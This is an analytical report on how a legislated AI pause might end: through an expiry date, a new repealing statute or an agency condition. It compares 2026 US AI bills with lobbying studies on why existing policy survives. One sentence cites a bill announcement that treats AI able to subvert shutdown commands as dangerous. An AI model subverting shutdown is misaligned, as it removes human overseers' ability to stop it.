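# The status quo advantage in lobbying and how an AI pause should end by default

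## What a pause's default is, and how current bills set it

An AI pause is a legal halt to some class of AI development, such as training the most capable models, or to the infrastructure AI runs on, such as data centers. The word implies that the halt will end. Two bills in the United States Congress in 2026 would impose a pause, and they differ in what would end it. This difference may matter a good deal, because large studies of lobbying find that existing policy usually survives attempts to change it. Once enacted, a pause would itself be existing policy, but whether it would be protected in the same way depends on the law's terms for ending it.

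Suppose Congress passes a pause and the president signs it. Over the next two years, members introduce other AI bills, but none becomes law. If the statute has no end date, the pause is still in force. If it had an eighteen-month limit, the pause lapsed six months ago without a vote to end it. If the pause was to last until an agency wrote safety rules, it is still in force only if the agency hasn't written them.

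Lobbying researchers use "status quo" for the policy in force when a lobbying campaign begins. The default is what the law will be if nobody passes anything new. The two are the same for most statutes, which have no end date, but they differ when a law has an expiry clause (or sunset), which ends the law on a set date unless Congress renews it. A month before a three-year pause expires, the status quo is a pause and the default is no pause. The mobilization burden, which is the work of assembling the votes and attention needed to change the default, falls on whoever dislikes the default. Under an expiry clause, those can be the people defending the status quo.

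### What it takes to change a federal law

To become law, a bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in the same form, and normally the president must sign it. The House passes bills by simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. The Senate does too, but its rules usually require 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate first, so 41 senators can block most bills. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain one if everyone votes. The main exception to the 60-vote rule is budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority of the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures. The same thresholds apply to laws that create, renew or repeal a pause.

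Most bills never reach those votes, because a committee has to take them up and the majority's leaders have to give them floor time. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) follows a bipartisan AI package through this stage. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the package and split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The House Science Committee cleared the bills within its remit over the summer, but none of them had reached the floor by September 17, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The day before, 107 House Democrats had asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Getting a bill to the floor is as much a part of the mobilization burden as winning the final vote, even for a package with sponsors from both parties.

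### A pause that lasts until a new law ends it

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) on March 25, 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, but they could still train and run models in existing ones. A site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models at scale, or if its peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either liquid cooling or very dense power supply to its server racks.

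Under section 3(b), construction may not start or continue until Congress has enacted one or more laws that contain a long list of safeguards and a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium". The safeguards include federal review and approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job displacement, and a share for the public in the wealth that AI companies generate. The laws must also ensure that any data center built afterwards does not raise household electricity bills or harm the environment, takes no government subsidy, creates union jobs, and can be rejected by the affected community.

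The word "expressly" means that construction would stay unlawful until a statute explicitly lifted the ban, even if Congress had enacted every safeguard on the list. Without that word, companies could claim in court that a later AI safety law setting conditions for new data centers had ended the pause by implication, since Congress would have little reason to set conditions for something that remained illegal.

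But the clause constrains later Congresses less than it seems to. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal section 3 without requiring product review or union jobs in exchange. The list of safeguards is best read as the sponsor's conditions for ending the pause. It may have political force, since members who voted to lift the ban without the safeguards would have to explain themselves, but no court would hold a later Congress to it. The legal effect is a standing pause, which stays in force until a new law ends it, even if Congress takes twenty years to act.

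The same bill has an export ban that ends in a different way. Section 4 would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI use to any country without laws comparable to those on Sanders's list. A country's legislature could end the ban on exports to that country by passing such laws, without a vote in Congress. Even a short bill can therefore contain more than one ending rule, so it makes sense to examine the default for each provision separately.

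### A pause that ends when an agency is ready

Public calls for a pause have often tied its end to an event. The findings in Sanders's data center bill include a statement, backed by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. The findings also include the 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked for a halt of "at least 6 months" but gave no rule for ending it.

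A second bill, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, also ties the end of a pause to an event of this kind. They unveiled it on September 23, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes two separate restrictions. The first permanently bans developing or deploying superintelligence, meaning roughly AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could disempower humanity. The second pauses "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level regulator is "up and running" and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke either restriction would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

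This is a conditional pause. It ends when the department meets the condition, without another vote in Congress. If Congress passes nothing for two years, the pause may or may not have ended, depending on how quickly the department opened, hired people and finished its rules. Congress can still affect the timing, because it appropriates the money for departments and the Senate confirms the people who lead them. A department without funds or a secretary could leave the condition unmet for a long time. A president who wanted the pause over could presumably open the department fast and have it issue thin rules. The sponsors' phrase "up and running" is open to dispute, and companies might well ask a court to decide when the department has reached that point.

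The end of this pause would not restore the previous law. Developers of advanced systems would then need federal approval before deploying them, according to the Los Angeles Times report. The permanent ban would also stay, and as with the data center moratorium, only a new act of Congress could remove it.

What a developer needs before it can proceed therefore depends on whether the ban or the pause covers its system, and the sponsors have defined that boundary differently in different documents. The summary from Sanders and Casar counts as superintelligence any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their statement on introducing the bill, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the AI to exceed human performance across most domains.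 An earlier announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also included in the ban systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. A model about as good as a skilled professional in many fields falls under the ban as the summary words it, so its developer needs an act of Congress. The same model probably falls under the pause as the later statement words it, in which case the developer needs the department to finish its rules and approve the model.

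The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules.

### A law that ends on a date

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) contains the clearest recent example of an expiry clause in AI legislation, though it would not pause AI. Obernolte and Trahan released this discussion draft on June 4 and later split it into separate bills. Section 121 would bar states from regulating the development of AI models but let them regulate how people use those models. Sections 111 and 112 would in turn place duties on large frontier developers, which the draft defines by revenue above $500 million and by the computing power behind their models. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and submit to regular audits by licensed independent organizations.

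Each of the three sections would expire three years after enactment "unless Congress acts to reauthorize it". The federal center that licenses the auditors would also end after three years. All of these provisions would still be law at the two-year mark, but they would expire a year later even if no one voted against them.

Developers would have up to a year to publish their plans and hire auditors, so those duties would bind for only about two of the three years. The limit on state law has no such delay. Because the expiring sections have separate expiry clauses, Congress could renew one and let another lapse. If Congress did nothing, companies would no longer have to let in auditors after three years, but AI employees who report violations would still be protected, because section 113 has no end date.

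Expiry would also presumably let states enforce their laws on model development again, since the draft forbids enforcement but leaves those laws on the books. Saxena reported that Trahan's office named two California statutes the limit would cover, one on training data summaries and one on watermarks for AI content, and said the bill would federalize frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

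*AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) interprets the draft's expiry clause as part of a bargain. A 2025 attempt to block state AI laws for ten years had failed, and the drafters hoped that three years, together with the audits, would be easier to accept. Erin Houchin, one of the draft's Republican supporters, may have suggested another reason in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). She said that the bill "ensures Congress remains engaged" as the technology changes. An expiry date would do that, although she did not mention the clause.

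The safety provisions are now in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, introduced on July 23 and referred the same day to two House committees, with no further action as of early September. Saxena reported that Obernolte told a broadband industry conference in mid-September that he hoped for a hearing in November, and that the separate pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December. It is unclear whether the three-year limit survived the split. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes audits, incident reports and a uniform national standard, but mentions no end date for any of them. This is weak evidence that the sponsors dropped the limit, because a press release can easily omit a clause from the bill.

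### What evidence could settle who carries the burden

A bill's wording determines what happens if nobody acts, but not how hard it is to act, which is what the argument over ending rules is mostly about. An expiry clause might nearly guarantee that a pause ends, or Congress might routinely extend the pause every few years in a larger bill. A pause with no expiry date might be nearly impossible to lift, or Congress might lift it in the first year that the industry lobbies seriously against it.

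Broad samples of lobbying issues can show how often defenders of existing policy win, and whether money changes that. But if the defenders in those samples were mostly businesses, a high survival rate for existing policy might reflect the strength of business as much as any advantage of the status quo, and the finding might not apply to a pause that a rich industry wants to end. The samples are also more useful if they separate the status quo from the default, since only an expiring law, which lapses unless renewed, shows which of the two has the advantage.

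Earlier restrictions provide more direct evidence on this. For restrictions with an end date, one can count how often Congress extended them and check whether each extension passed on its own or inside a spending or defense bill that members felt they had to pass. For standing restrictions, one can count how often Congress lifted them over a similar number of years. AI lobbying in 2025 and 2026 can give some idea of whether this industry and its opponents behave like the groups in the older cases.

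The two counts are not a fair comparison as they stand, because legislators tend to attach an expiry clause when support for a measure is thin, as Obernolte and Trahan seem to have done. Such a measure may be more likely to die under any ending rule, so a low renewal rate could come from the clause or from the weak support. The best evidence of the clause's own effect would be cases where the restriction lapsed even though its support stayed strong.

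## What a study of 98 Washington lobbying issues found

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied a random sample of 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002. The sample was meant to be more typical than the famous fights or floor votes that many studies examine, since most of what lobbyists work on gets little press and much of it never comes to a vote. Their 2008 manuscript, available online, supports the claims that money predicts outcomes weakly and that existing policy usually survives. But its findings apply better to an AI pause that lasts until Congress repeals it than to one that expires.

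### How the researchers chose the issues

Nobody keeps a list of everything lobbyists want, so the researchers sampled issues indirectly. Organizations that lobby Congress must file reports naming the issues they work on. In 1996, 5,907 organizations filed reports that mentioned a total of 49,518 issues. The researchers drew organizations at random from these reports, with each one's chance of selection proportional to the number of issues it mentioned. They asked a lobbyist on each organization's staff to name the last federal issue he or she had dealt with, and added that issue to the sample. Of the 173 lobbyists they approached, 98 agreed to talk.

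The two steps offset each other. A company that listed 100 issues was 100 times as likely to be selected as a group that listed one, but each of its issues then had only a 1-in-100 chance of being the latest. An issue that hundreds of organizations lobbied on was still much more likely to be selected than one that involved three. The sample therefore includes both the national fight over trade with China and a campaign to stop the sale of bear organs. It contains no lawsuits, and probably too few of the small regulatory matters that never involve Congress.

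The researchers then interviewed other people involved in each issue, 315 in all, and sorted the participants into 214 sides. A side is everyone who wants the same outcome, whether or not they work together. It can include members of Congress and agency officials, who made up about 40 percent of the 2,221 advocates in the study. The typical issue had two sides, one seeking a particular change and one trying to prevent it.

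The researchers checked each issue's outcome at the end of the two-year Congress in which they first heard of it, and again after the next Congress. They recorded each outcome as no change, modest change or significant change. A significant change had a large effect on the people it covered and generally gave its advocates most or all of what they wanted. The change on newborn hearing tests was modest, because health professionals wanted standard insurance coverage and got 22 state grants of about $150,000 each. Granting China permanent normal trade relations was a significant change.

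### How often existing policy survived

Policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four. The number of modest changes stayed at 13, while significant changes rose from 17 to 27, about twice the number of modest ones.

The status quo survived on 58 of the 98 issues, or about 59 percent. Researchers describe its advantage as overwhelming, and lobbied issues show it at less than full strength. Lobbyists prefer to work on policies that might change, so the policies in this sample were under more pressure than most. Baumgartner and colleagues note that a random sample of all federal policies would show less change. A pause that AI companies wanted to end would also be under pressure, so the lobbied issues are the better comparison for it. Among them, the chance that Congress or an agency changed the policy within four years was about two in five. Baumgartner and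 colleagues also list six issues on which significant change came after the four years, including bankruptcy and class action reform.

Modest changes are rare, plausibly because attention is scarce in Washington and leaders who take up an issue have usually already concluded that the policy is badly flawed. They have little reason to stop at a small adjustment. When the Environmental Protection Agency revised its limits on sulfur in gasoline, for example, it cut the permitted amount by 90 percent. If a pause followed this pattern, Congress would be more likely to leave it alone or lift most of it than to trim it a little each year.

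### Whether the richer side won

The authors first tested the effect of money by comparing six kinds of resources with whether each individual organization got what it wanted. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. None of the correlations they found reached 0.10, and several were slightly negative. The largest was 0.08, for the assets of businesses.

Organizations rarely lobby alone, so the researchers also added up the resources of everyone on a side. Correlations between a side's success and its lobbying spending, campaign contributions, former officials on the payroll, members and assets ranged from -0.04 to 0.13, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Support from committee leaders and senior agency officials correlated somewhat more strongly with success, at 0.10 to 0.18.

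Finally, they compared the sides within each issue. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent of 64 issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47 percent. Across eight kinds of resources, the side with more won between 45 and 56 percent of the time.

According to the study, if money bought influence, the bigger spender would win 80 percent of the time, or at least 60 percent. The data rule out 80 percent. But with only 64 issues, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the results on lobbying spending are consistent with the bigger spender winning 60 percent of the time.

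According to the publisher's synopsis of the book by Baumgartner and colleagues, resources explain "less than five percent" of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. The synopsis gives no calculation, but the correlations suggest a similar figure. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one thing that goes along with variation in another. The largest correlation for a side's material resources, 0.13, squares to less than 2 percent, and the 0.18 for senior allies squares to about 3 percent.

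Resources can explain less than 5 percent of the variation in who wins and still change a side's chances by more than five percentage points. Suppose half of all challengers have few resources and win 17 percent of the time, while the other half have many and win 32 percent of the time. Resources nearly double a challenger's chances, yet they explain only about 3 percent of the variation in who wins, because most challengers in both groups lose. The 17 and 32 percent are the authors' own estimates for weakly and strongly resourced challengers, so the synopsis is compatible with money mattering a fair amount.

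The correlations are low partly because wealthy groups tend to face wealthy opponents. On issues where policy didn't change, the two sides' resources had a correlation of 0.44, or 0.27 if a few very large fights are excluded. A strong campaign for change gives opponents a reason to get involved, a response political scientists call counter-mobilization.

Alliances also mix rich and poor groups. Telephone companies paid for the whole campaign to abolish a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills, but they recruited consumer groups and organizations representing Mexican Americans to represent it publicly. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fought each other over prices, lobbied together for federal money to buy AIDS drugs. The companies contributed $5,000 each and the activist groups $500 each. A poor group wins or loses along with its rich allies, which weakens any link between an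 organization's own wealth and its success.

### What a resource advantage was worth

The raw correlations mix sides that wanted change with sides that didn't. Baumgartner and colleagues also analyzed the two separately, measuring each side's comparative resource advantage, or its resources minus its opponents'. Their resource index combines ten measures, including lobbying spending, campaign contributions and the number of former officials lobbying for the side. The index predates super PACs, which since 2010 have been able to raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

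They then estimated how the chance of success varied with this advantage, holding constant factors such as the administration's position and the support of committee leaders. They used one model for 63 sides that defended existing policy and another for 107 that challenged it. The table shows the estimated chance of success after two years.

| Situation | Defenders of existing policy | Challengers |
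|---|---|---|
| Weak resources relative to opponents (20th percentile) | 76% | 17% |
| Strong resources relative to opponents (80th percentile) | 94% | 32% |
| Administration not on the opposing side | 88% | 24% |
| Administration on the opposing side | 29% | 6% |

More resources helped both defenders and challengers, but defenders with weak resources still did far better than challengers with strong ones (76 percent versus 32 percent). This is the study's most direct evidence that the status quo advantage is larger than that of money.

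The comparison has some weaknesses. The two columns partly count the same outcomes, since defenders win when challengers lose. Defenders also almost always wanted the same thing, while challengers were divided among themselves on 22 issues, so some of them would have been disappointed even if policy had changed.

The effect of resources shrank over time. After four years, it was about half as large for defenders and no longer statistically significant, and for challengers it had almost disappeared. Money may get a proposal onto the agenda sooner without much effect on the final outcome. If so, AI companies' money might do more to bring forward a vote on lifting a pause than to change the result. But the four-year model for challengers explains very little of who won, so it is weak evidence.

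One camp's resources exceeded the other's by at least one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, on only 19 issues. Challengers had this advantage on 12 of them, and policy changed on 5 of those 12. Defenders had it on the other 7 and kept the existing policy on 6.

The manuscript describes this as the wealthy side tending to win, which is fair for defenders but overstates how well challengers did. Challengers with a large resource advantage won 5 of 12 cases, or 42 percent. Policy changed on 32 of the 80 issues that had organized camps for and against change, or 40 percent, so the advantage seems to have added almost nothing to challengers' usual chances. With only 12 cases, however, the true success rate for rich challengers could easily be anywhere from a fifth to two-thirds.

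### Business against unions and citizen groups

The study gives some evidence that business power alone doesn't explain why existing policy survived so often. Businesses were on opposing sides of most issues, so a win for one business was often a loss for others.

Business won on 9 of the 11 issues where it opposed labor. Against coalitions that joined citizen groups with unions or professional associations, it won on 9 of 16, which the study calls a draw. The study defines a citizen group as one that lobbies for a cause unconnected to its members' jobs or businesses, as AI safety organizations mostly do.

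The citizen groups achieved this with much less money. They spent an average of about $178,000 on lobbying over six months, compared with about $1 million for individual companies. They made up 26 percent of the interest groups that other participants named as major players, but only about 14 percent of registered lobbying organizations. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that citizen groups often have public legitimacy and allies in government, which partly make up for their lack of money.

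These counts don't show who was defending existing policy. The status quo may have helped business as much as money did in some of its wins over labor, and it may have helped citizen groups in their seven wins too. The counts suggest that groups like those behind a pause can compete with business, but they can't show whether such groups do better when defending existing policy than when trying to change it.

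### Why the president counted for more than money

An administration that pushed for change cut defenders' estimated chance of success by 59 points, from 88 percent to 29. Moving from strong to weak resources lowered it by only 18 points. In the underlying counts, the administration pushed for change on 12 issues, and policy changed significantly on 7 of them within two years and 8 within four. It defended existing policy on 18 issues, and policy changed significantly on only 1 of them within two years and 3 within four.

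This is partly because a president can sometimes act without Congress. AIDS and human rights groups wanted to let African countries use cheap generic versions of patented AIDS drugs, and the drug companies had more resources than they did. Congress dropped a measure allowing the generics from a trade bill, but President Clinton put it into effect by executive order. Presidents can also veto bills, and they easily get attention that even a rich trade association has to compete for. Once a president makes an issue a priority, officials and lobbyists expect action on it and adjust their plans, which makes action more likely.

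Money also tends to attract opposing money, whereas no one can recruit a second president.

Some of the difference may come from presidents choosing fights they expect to win. The administration was active on only about a third of the issues, and Baumgartner and colleagues observe that presidents look for proposals that are likely to work. But that probably doesn't explain all of such a large difference, because presidents can also do some things on their own authority.

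A pause would therefore depend heavily on who was president, which can change quickly. In 1997 the Interior Department's top lawyer decided that an 1872 law allowed mining companies only one processing site for each claim. The industry asked Congress to overturn the decision. It won in the Senate but not the House, and got an exemption for only one proposed mine. After George W. Bush took office in 2001, his appointees rescinded the policy. Advocates of change had wanted a moratorium on road building in national forests, and Bush partly reversed Clinton's policy on that issue too.

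Both were policies the executive branch could revise. A conditional pause like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill would be similarly vulnerable to a change of president. A president who opposed a standing pause would still need Congress to repeal it, though the administration could enforce the ban weakly in the meantime.

### Where the advantage of existing policy comes from

Much of the advantage seems to come from neglect. Participants complained of a lack of interest, attention or support for over 40 percent of the positions the researchers examined. Seventeen issues had no active conflict, but proposals could still fail. The campaign against the phone tax had money, a broad coalition and no organized opposition, but Congress didn't repeal the tax during the study.

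Lack of attention would probably protect an AI pause less than it protects most laws, because the pause would be one of the most visible laws in the country. Policy changed significantly on 4 of the 7 most visible issues in the sample. However, three of those 4 were major presidential initiatives, and across all 98 issues visibility had almost no correlation with change. A highly visible pause might be easier to overturn, but seven issues are too few to establish that.

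Other sources of the advantage would help a pause more. Defenders of any policy can warn that changing it might cost more than expected or have unintended consequences, and people tend to respond more strongly to threats than to opportunities. This argument would help opponents of a pause while Congress was deciding whether to enact one, but once the pause was law, its supporters could use it against resuming development.

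The committee chairs and party leaders who decide what gets a vote have often helped write the existing policy, and are slow to accept that it has failed. This would help a pause for as long as the leaders who wrote it kept those positions. But Baumgartner and colleagues put the most weight on the people around an established policy. There are usually hundreds or thousands of officials, professionals and business people who know why the policy exists and what would follow from changing it, and they can quickly answer a lobbyist who leaves out inconvenient facts. A pause would have few such people at first, although a new agency and the companies it regulated might supply them in time.

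### Why the sample reveals little about renewals

Most of the laws in the sample had no approaching end date. Baumgartner and colleagues note that scheduled reauthorizations are a significant part of Congress's agenda but were a relatively small part of lobbyists' work. The sample includes a few, such as American membership in the World Trade Organization, a tax credit for wind power and the 2002 farm bill, but too few to estimate how often Congress renews an expiring law.

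Another problem is that, for issues before Congress, the authors defined the status quo as the policy in force before that Congress began. Under this definition, a group that wanted to renew the wind credit was presumably defending the status quo, and a renewal would count as no change. But the credit would have lapsed if Congress had done nothing, so its supporters needed a new law. The 58 issues without change may therefore include a few where existing policy survived only because its supporters won a vote.

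In the lopsided cases, wealthy defenders won on 6 of 7 issues and wealthy challengers on 5 of 12. An industry that opposed an expiring pause would be partly in both positions, because it would be challenging the status quo with the default on its side. If defenders usually win because inaction suits them, the industry would have the advantage as the expiry date approached. If defenders win because of friendly committee chairs and fear of the unknown, supporters of the pause would keep some of the advantage even though they would need a vote to extend it. The study can't separate these explanations, because the status quo and the default were the same on most of its issues.

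The few issues with scheduled deadlines do suggest that an end date changes when people lobby. On 87 of the 98 issues, lobbying continued after the first two-year period. The exceptions included several reauthorizations, which participants left alone until the next deadline. The trade embargo on Cuba, which had no deadline, drew constant pressure. Farm groups had wanted it relaxed for decades, and from 2001 they had a bill introduced in every Congress without coming close to passing it. Supporters of a standing AI pause might face a similar campaign every year. If the pause instead expired by default, they might have a quieter period before they had to win a fight to renew it.

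A deadline also gives Congress an occasion to rewrite a law. The 2002 farm bill, one of the significant changes in the sample, was a scheduled renewal. Congress could likewise renew an AI pause but make its terms much weaker.

Before 2000, normal trade relations with China had to be extended every year. Businesses already had the policy they wanted, but they still fought one of the largest lobbying battles in the study to make it permanent, which gives some idea of how valuable it can be to escape regular renewals.

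### Existing policy as the product of earlier lobbying

The authors' main explanation for the weak link between money and outcomes also limits what that link implies for a pause. Every issue in their sample concerned an existing policy, which wealthy groups had often had years to shape. Banks, for instance, had secured a student loan system in which they lent to students at a profit and the government guaranteed repayment. In later fights, they were defending that system.

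If wealthy groups already have most of what they can get, the next change is about as likely to go against them as to favor them. A sample of attempted changes will then show little effect of money, even if money did a lot to shape the existing policies. Baumgartner and colleagues expect policy to respond more to shifts in the balance of forces, such as an election or a newly organized group, than to how powerful each side already is.

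After an AI disaster, a pause could pass because public alarm briefly outweighed an industry that normally has more lobbyists and more money. As the alarm faded, the balance would shift back toward the industry, and according to the authors, policy tends to follow such shifts. They expect a rich side to beat a much weaker one, but they think such mismatches are rare because a policy that badly hurt many powerful groups would have had trouble passing in the first place. A crisis could allow such a policy to pass.

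The closest case in the study is a set of workplace rules on physical strain. Unions had sought them for years, and the Clinton administration issued them after the November 2000 election. Business groups were furious, and the Republican Congress revoked the rules shortly after Bush took office, before they took effect. Supporters had secured the rules while their allies held power but had not persuaded the people who came next.

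Other new restrictions lasted. Congress required safer needles in hospitals without an opposing vote, and nobody tried to repeal the law. The limits on sulfur in gasoline threatened to bankrupt small refineries, but they stayed in force through the same change of president that ended the workplace rules, and the Bush administration later extended them to diesel. The sulfur limits had strong scientific evidence behind them and the support of both car makers and environmental groups. A pause with that kind of support, including from some large companies, would have a better chance of lasting than one passed over the whole industry's objections.

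## Whether other studies agree that money predicts little

Researchers who used other samples have mostly confirmed that spending is a poor predictor of who wins. But a weak correlation between money and winning doesn't prove that money has little effect, and studies of that effect are fewer and less consistent. If lobbying money rarely changed outcomes, supporters of an AI pause could mostly ignore the industry's budget. If money does change outcomes but opposing sides usually spend enough to offset each other, a pause would be safe only while its supporters could keep up with the industry's spending.

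### Proposals taken from opinion polls

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) was much larger than the study of 98 issues and started from opinion polls instead of lobbying reports. It examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a specific change in federal policy. Gilens and his assistants checked whether each change happened within four years.

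Popular proposals usually failed. Changes favored by a narrow majority of the public happened about 30 percent of the time, and those favored by 80 percent happened about 43 percent of the time. Even proposals with strong support from both affluent Americans and powerful interest groups succeeded only about 56 percent of the time. Gilens and Page attribute these low success rates to obstacles to majority rule in the American system, such as the two chambers of Congress and rules that let a minority block bills.

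Some of these proposals failed because nobody in Congress took them up. Pollsters ask about ideas that interest the public, and Gilens and Page couldn't distinguish the ideas that leaders ignored from those they considered and rejected. Either kind of failure would leave a pause in place. A bill to lift it could easily fail even if most voters had come to favor lifting it.

Gilens and Page used the positions of interest groups instead of measuring money directly. They included groups that *Fortune* magazine had listed as powerful and ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. For each proposal, they took the logarithm of the number of groups in favor (plus one) and subtracted the logarithm of the number opposed (plus one), counting mild positions as half. With logarithms, going from one group to two matters more than going from ten to eleven. In the 98-issue data, a similar count correlated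 at 0.73 with the full index of resources, so their measure is a reasonable stand-in for lobbying strength.

A proposal that five of these groups strongly opposed and none supported had an estimated 16 percent chance of success. When the groups were strongly in favor, the chance was 47 percent. Yet the groups' positions alone explained less than 3 percent of the variation in outcomes, so here too the correlation was weak even though the difference in the chance of success was large.

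The groups took positions on 1,357 of the proposals. In 55 percent of those cases, most of the groups involved opposed the change, and in 36 percent, most favored it. Business groups together had nearly twice the estimated influence of groups with mass memberships, such as unions, mainly because about twice as many business groups were active on each issue. The average business group was about as influential as the average membership group.

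These results seem to conflict with the 98-issue study. Baumgartner (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, reported a correlation of -0.02 between the number of *Fortune*-listed groups on a side and that side's success. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* offers a way to reconcile the two. Of the more than 10,000 organizations that pay for lobbying in Washington each year, perhaps only those with dozens of lobbyists and a constant presence can get much done. The 100 businesses that spent the most accounted for 37 to 48 percent of all business spending on lobbying between 1998 and 2012. Gilens and Page looked at organizations of this kind, while the 98-issue study included everyone.

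If this theory is right, the largest technology companies would be harder to beat on a pause than the average results suggest. But the spending figures don't show that the biggest spenders win, and the theory can't easily explain the -0.02, which is also about the most powerful groups. A simpler explanation may be that Gilens and Page subtracted each proposal's opponents from its supporters, whereas the -0.02 comes from counting only the groups on one side.

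Bashir (2015) criticized the statistical method that Gilens and Page used. Their best-known finding, that average citizens have almost no independent influence, is the most vulnerable to such criticism. The opinions of average and affluent Americans correlated at 0.78, which makes it hard for any model to separate their influence. The low success rate of popular proposals comes from a simple count, so it doesn't depend on the model.

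### Whether a bill is easier to stop than to pass

Several researchers have compared lobbying for a proposal with lobbying against it. In *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012), the political scientist Amy McKay estimated that it took about 3.5 lobbyists working for a proposal to offset one working against it.

*Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* reaches a similar conclusion using records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where organizations disclose their positions on individual bills. Lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially when it opposed them. It didn't seem to win committee members' votes, but it strongly predicted which bills got onto the agenda.

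Federal lobbying reports list the bills an organization worked on but not which side it took, so researchers studying Congress have to find that out from interviews or news reports. Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) lists Montana and Idaho among the states that make lobbyists disclose their positions, and describes a bill that would require the same in New York. These states' records could make it much easier to study thousands of bills.

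The state results are correlations, but the most likely bias would lead them to understate how much more effective opponents are than supporters. Groups probably lobby most on bills that have a real chance of passing, which would make supporters look more effective than they are and opponents look less effective.

A review of research on lobbying Congress, *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, gives 70 percent confidence to the claim that a dollar spent against a proposal does more than a dollar spent for it. One of the studies behind this judgment, Caldeira and Wright (1998), analyzed Senate votes on Supreme Court nominees and estimated that two fewer senators would have voted against Robert Bork if his opponents had lobbied 10 percent less. Bork lost by 16 votes, so this wouldn't have saved his nomination.

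Ballot measures seem to be an exception. In *Is spending more potent for or against a proposition?*, Stratmann (2006) studied television advertising on California ballot measures from 2000 to 2004, accounting for campaigns' strategic choices to advertise more in some races than others. Supporters' advertising was at least as effective as opponents'. A likely reason is that a measure on the ballot is certain to get a vote. In a legislature, opponents can win by keeping a bill off the agenda, and lobbying in the three states seemed to work at that stage. If this explains the difference, opponents of a bill would lose much of their advantage wherever a vote was guaranteed.

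Opposing a bill also does not always mean defending existing policy. A company that lobbied against renewing an expiring pause would be opposing a bill but trying to let existing policy end. The results above suggest that the company would have the advantage, but none of them separates out bills to renew expiring laws.

The president's position may matter more than the lobbying on either side. *Presidential Position-Taking, Presidential Success, and Interest Group Activity* (McKay and Webb, 2018) uses interviews with 776 lobbyists from 1983 and 1984. It finds that lobby groups had no significant additional effect on whether a proposal became policy once the president's position was accounted for. This fits the administration's large role in the 98-issue study, although an effect can also fall short of significance because the sample is too small.

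### Businesses that defended existing policy and lost

If existing policy has an advantage everywhere, businesses should do well in the European Union, where they often defend current rules against new regulation. *Brussels versus the Beltway* (Mahoney, 2008) compared lobbying in the United States and the European Union, using interviews with 149 lobbyists about 47 issues. According to *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015), Mahoney concluded that the type of group didn't affect its success. The 2015 study, which was larger, found that businesses did worse than citizen groups.

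They examined 70 laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed between 2008 and 2010. Commission officials identified 112 disputed issues in these proposals and the 1,043 companies, associations and other organizations that took positions on them. For each issue, the officials placed every position, the final outcome and the reversion point (where policy would have been without an agreement) on a scale from 0 to 100.

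An actor's score is the distance from its preferred policy to the reversion point, minus the distance from its preferred policy to the outcome. A positive score means the new law moved policy closer to what the actor wanted. In a dispute over tire noise, for example, manufacturers wanted no tightening of the limits. That position was also the reversion point, and it was set at 0 on the scale. Environmental groups wanted a strict limit, set at 100. The outcome was at 75, so the manufacturers scored -75 and the environmental groups scored 75.

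| | Businesses | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share that gained | 39% | 65% |
| Share that lost | 44% | 12% |
| Average score, all issues | -1.8 | 25.2 |
| Average score, high conflict among groups | -8.7 | 28.1 |
| Average score, low conflict among groups | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Average score, Parliament has full legislative powers | -2.6 | 30.8 |
| Average score, Parliament is mainly consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

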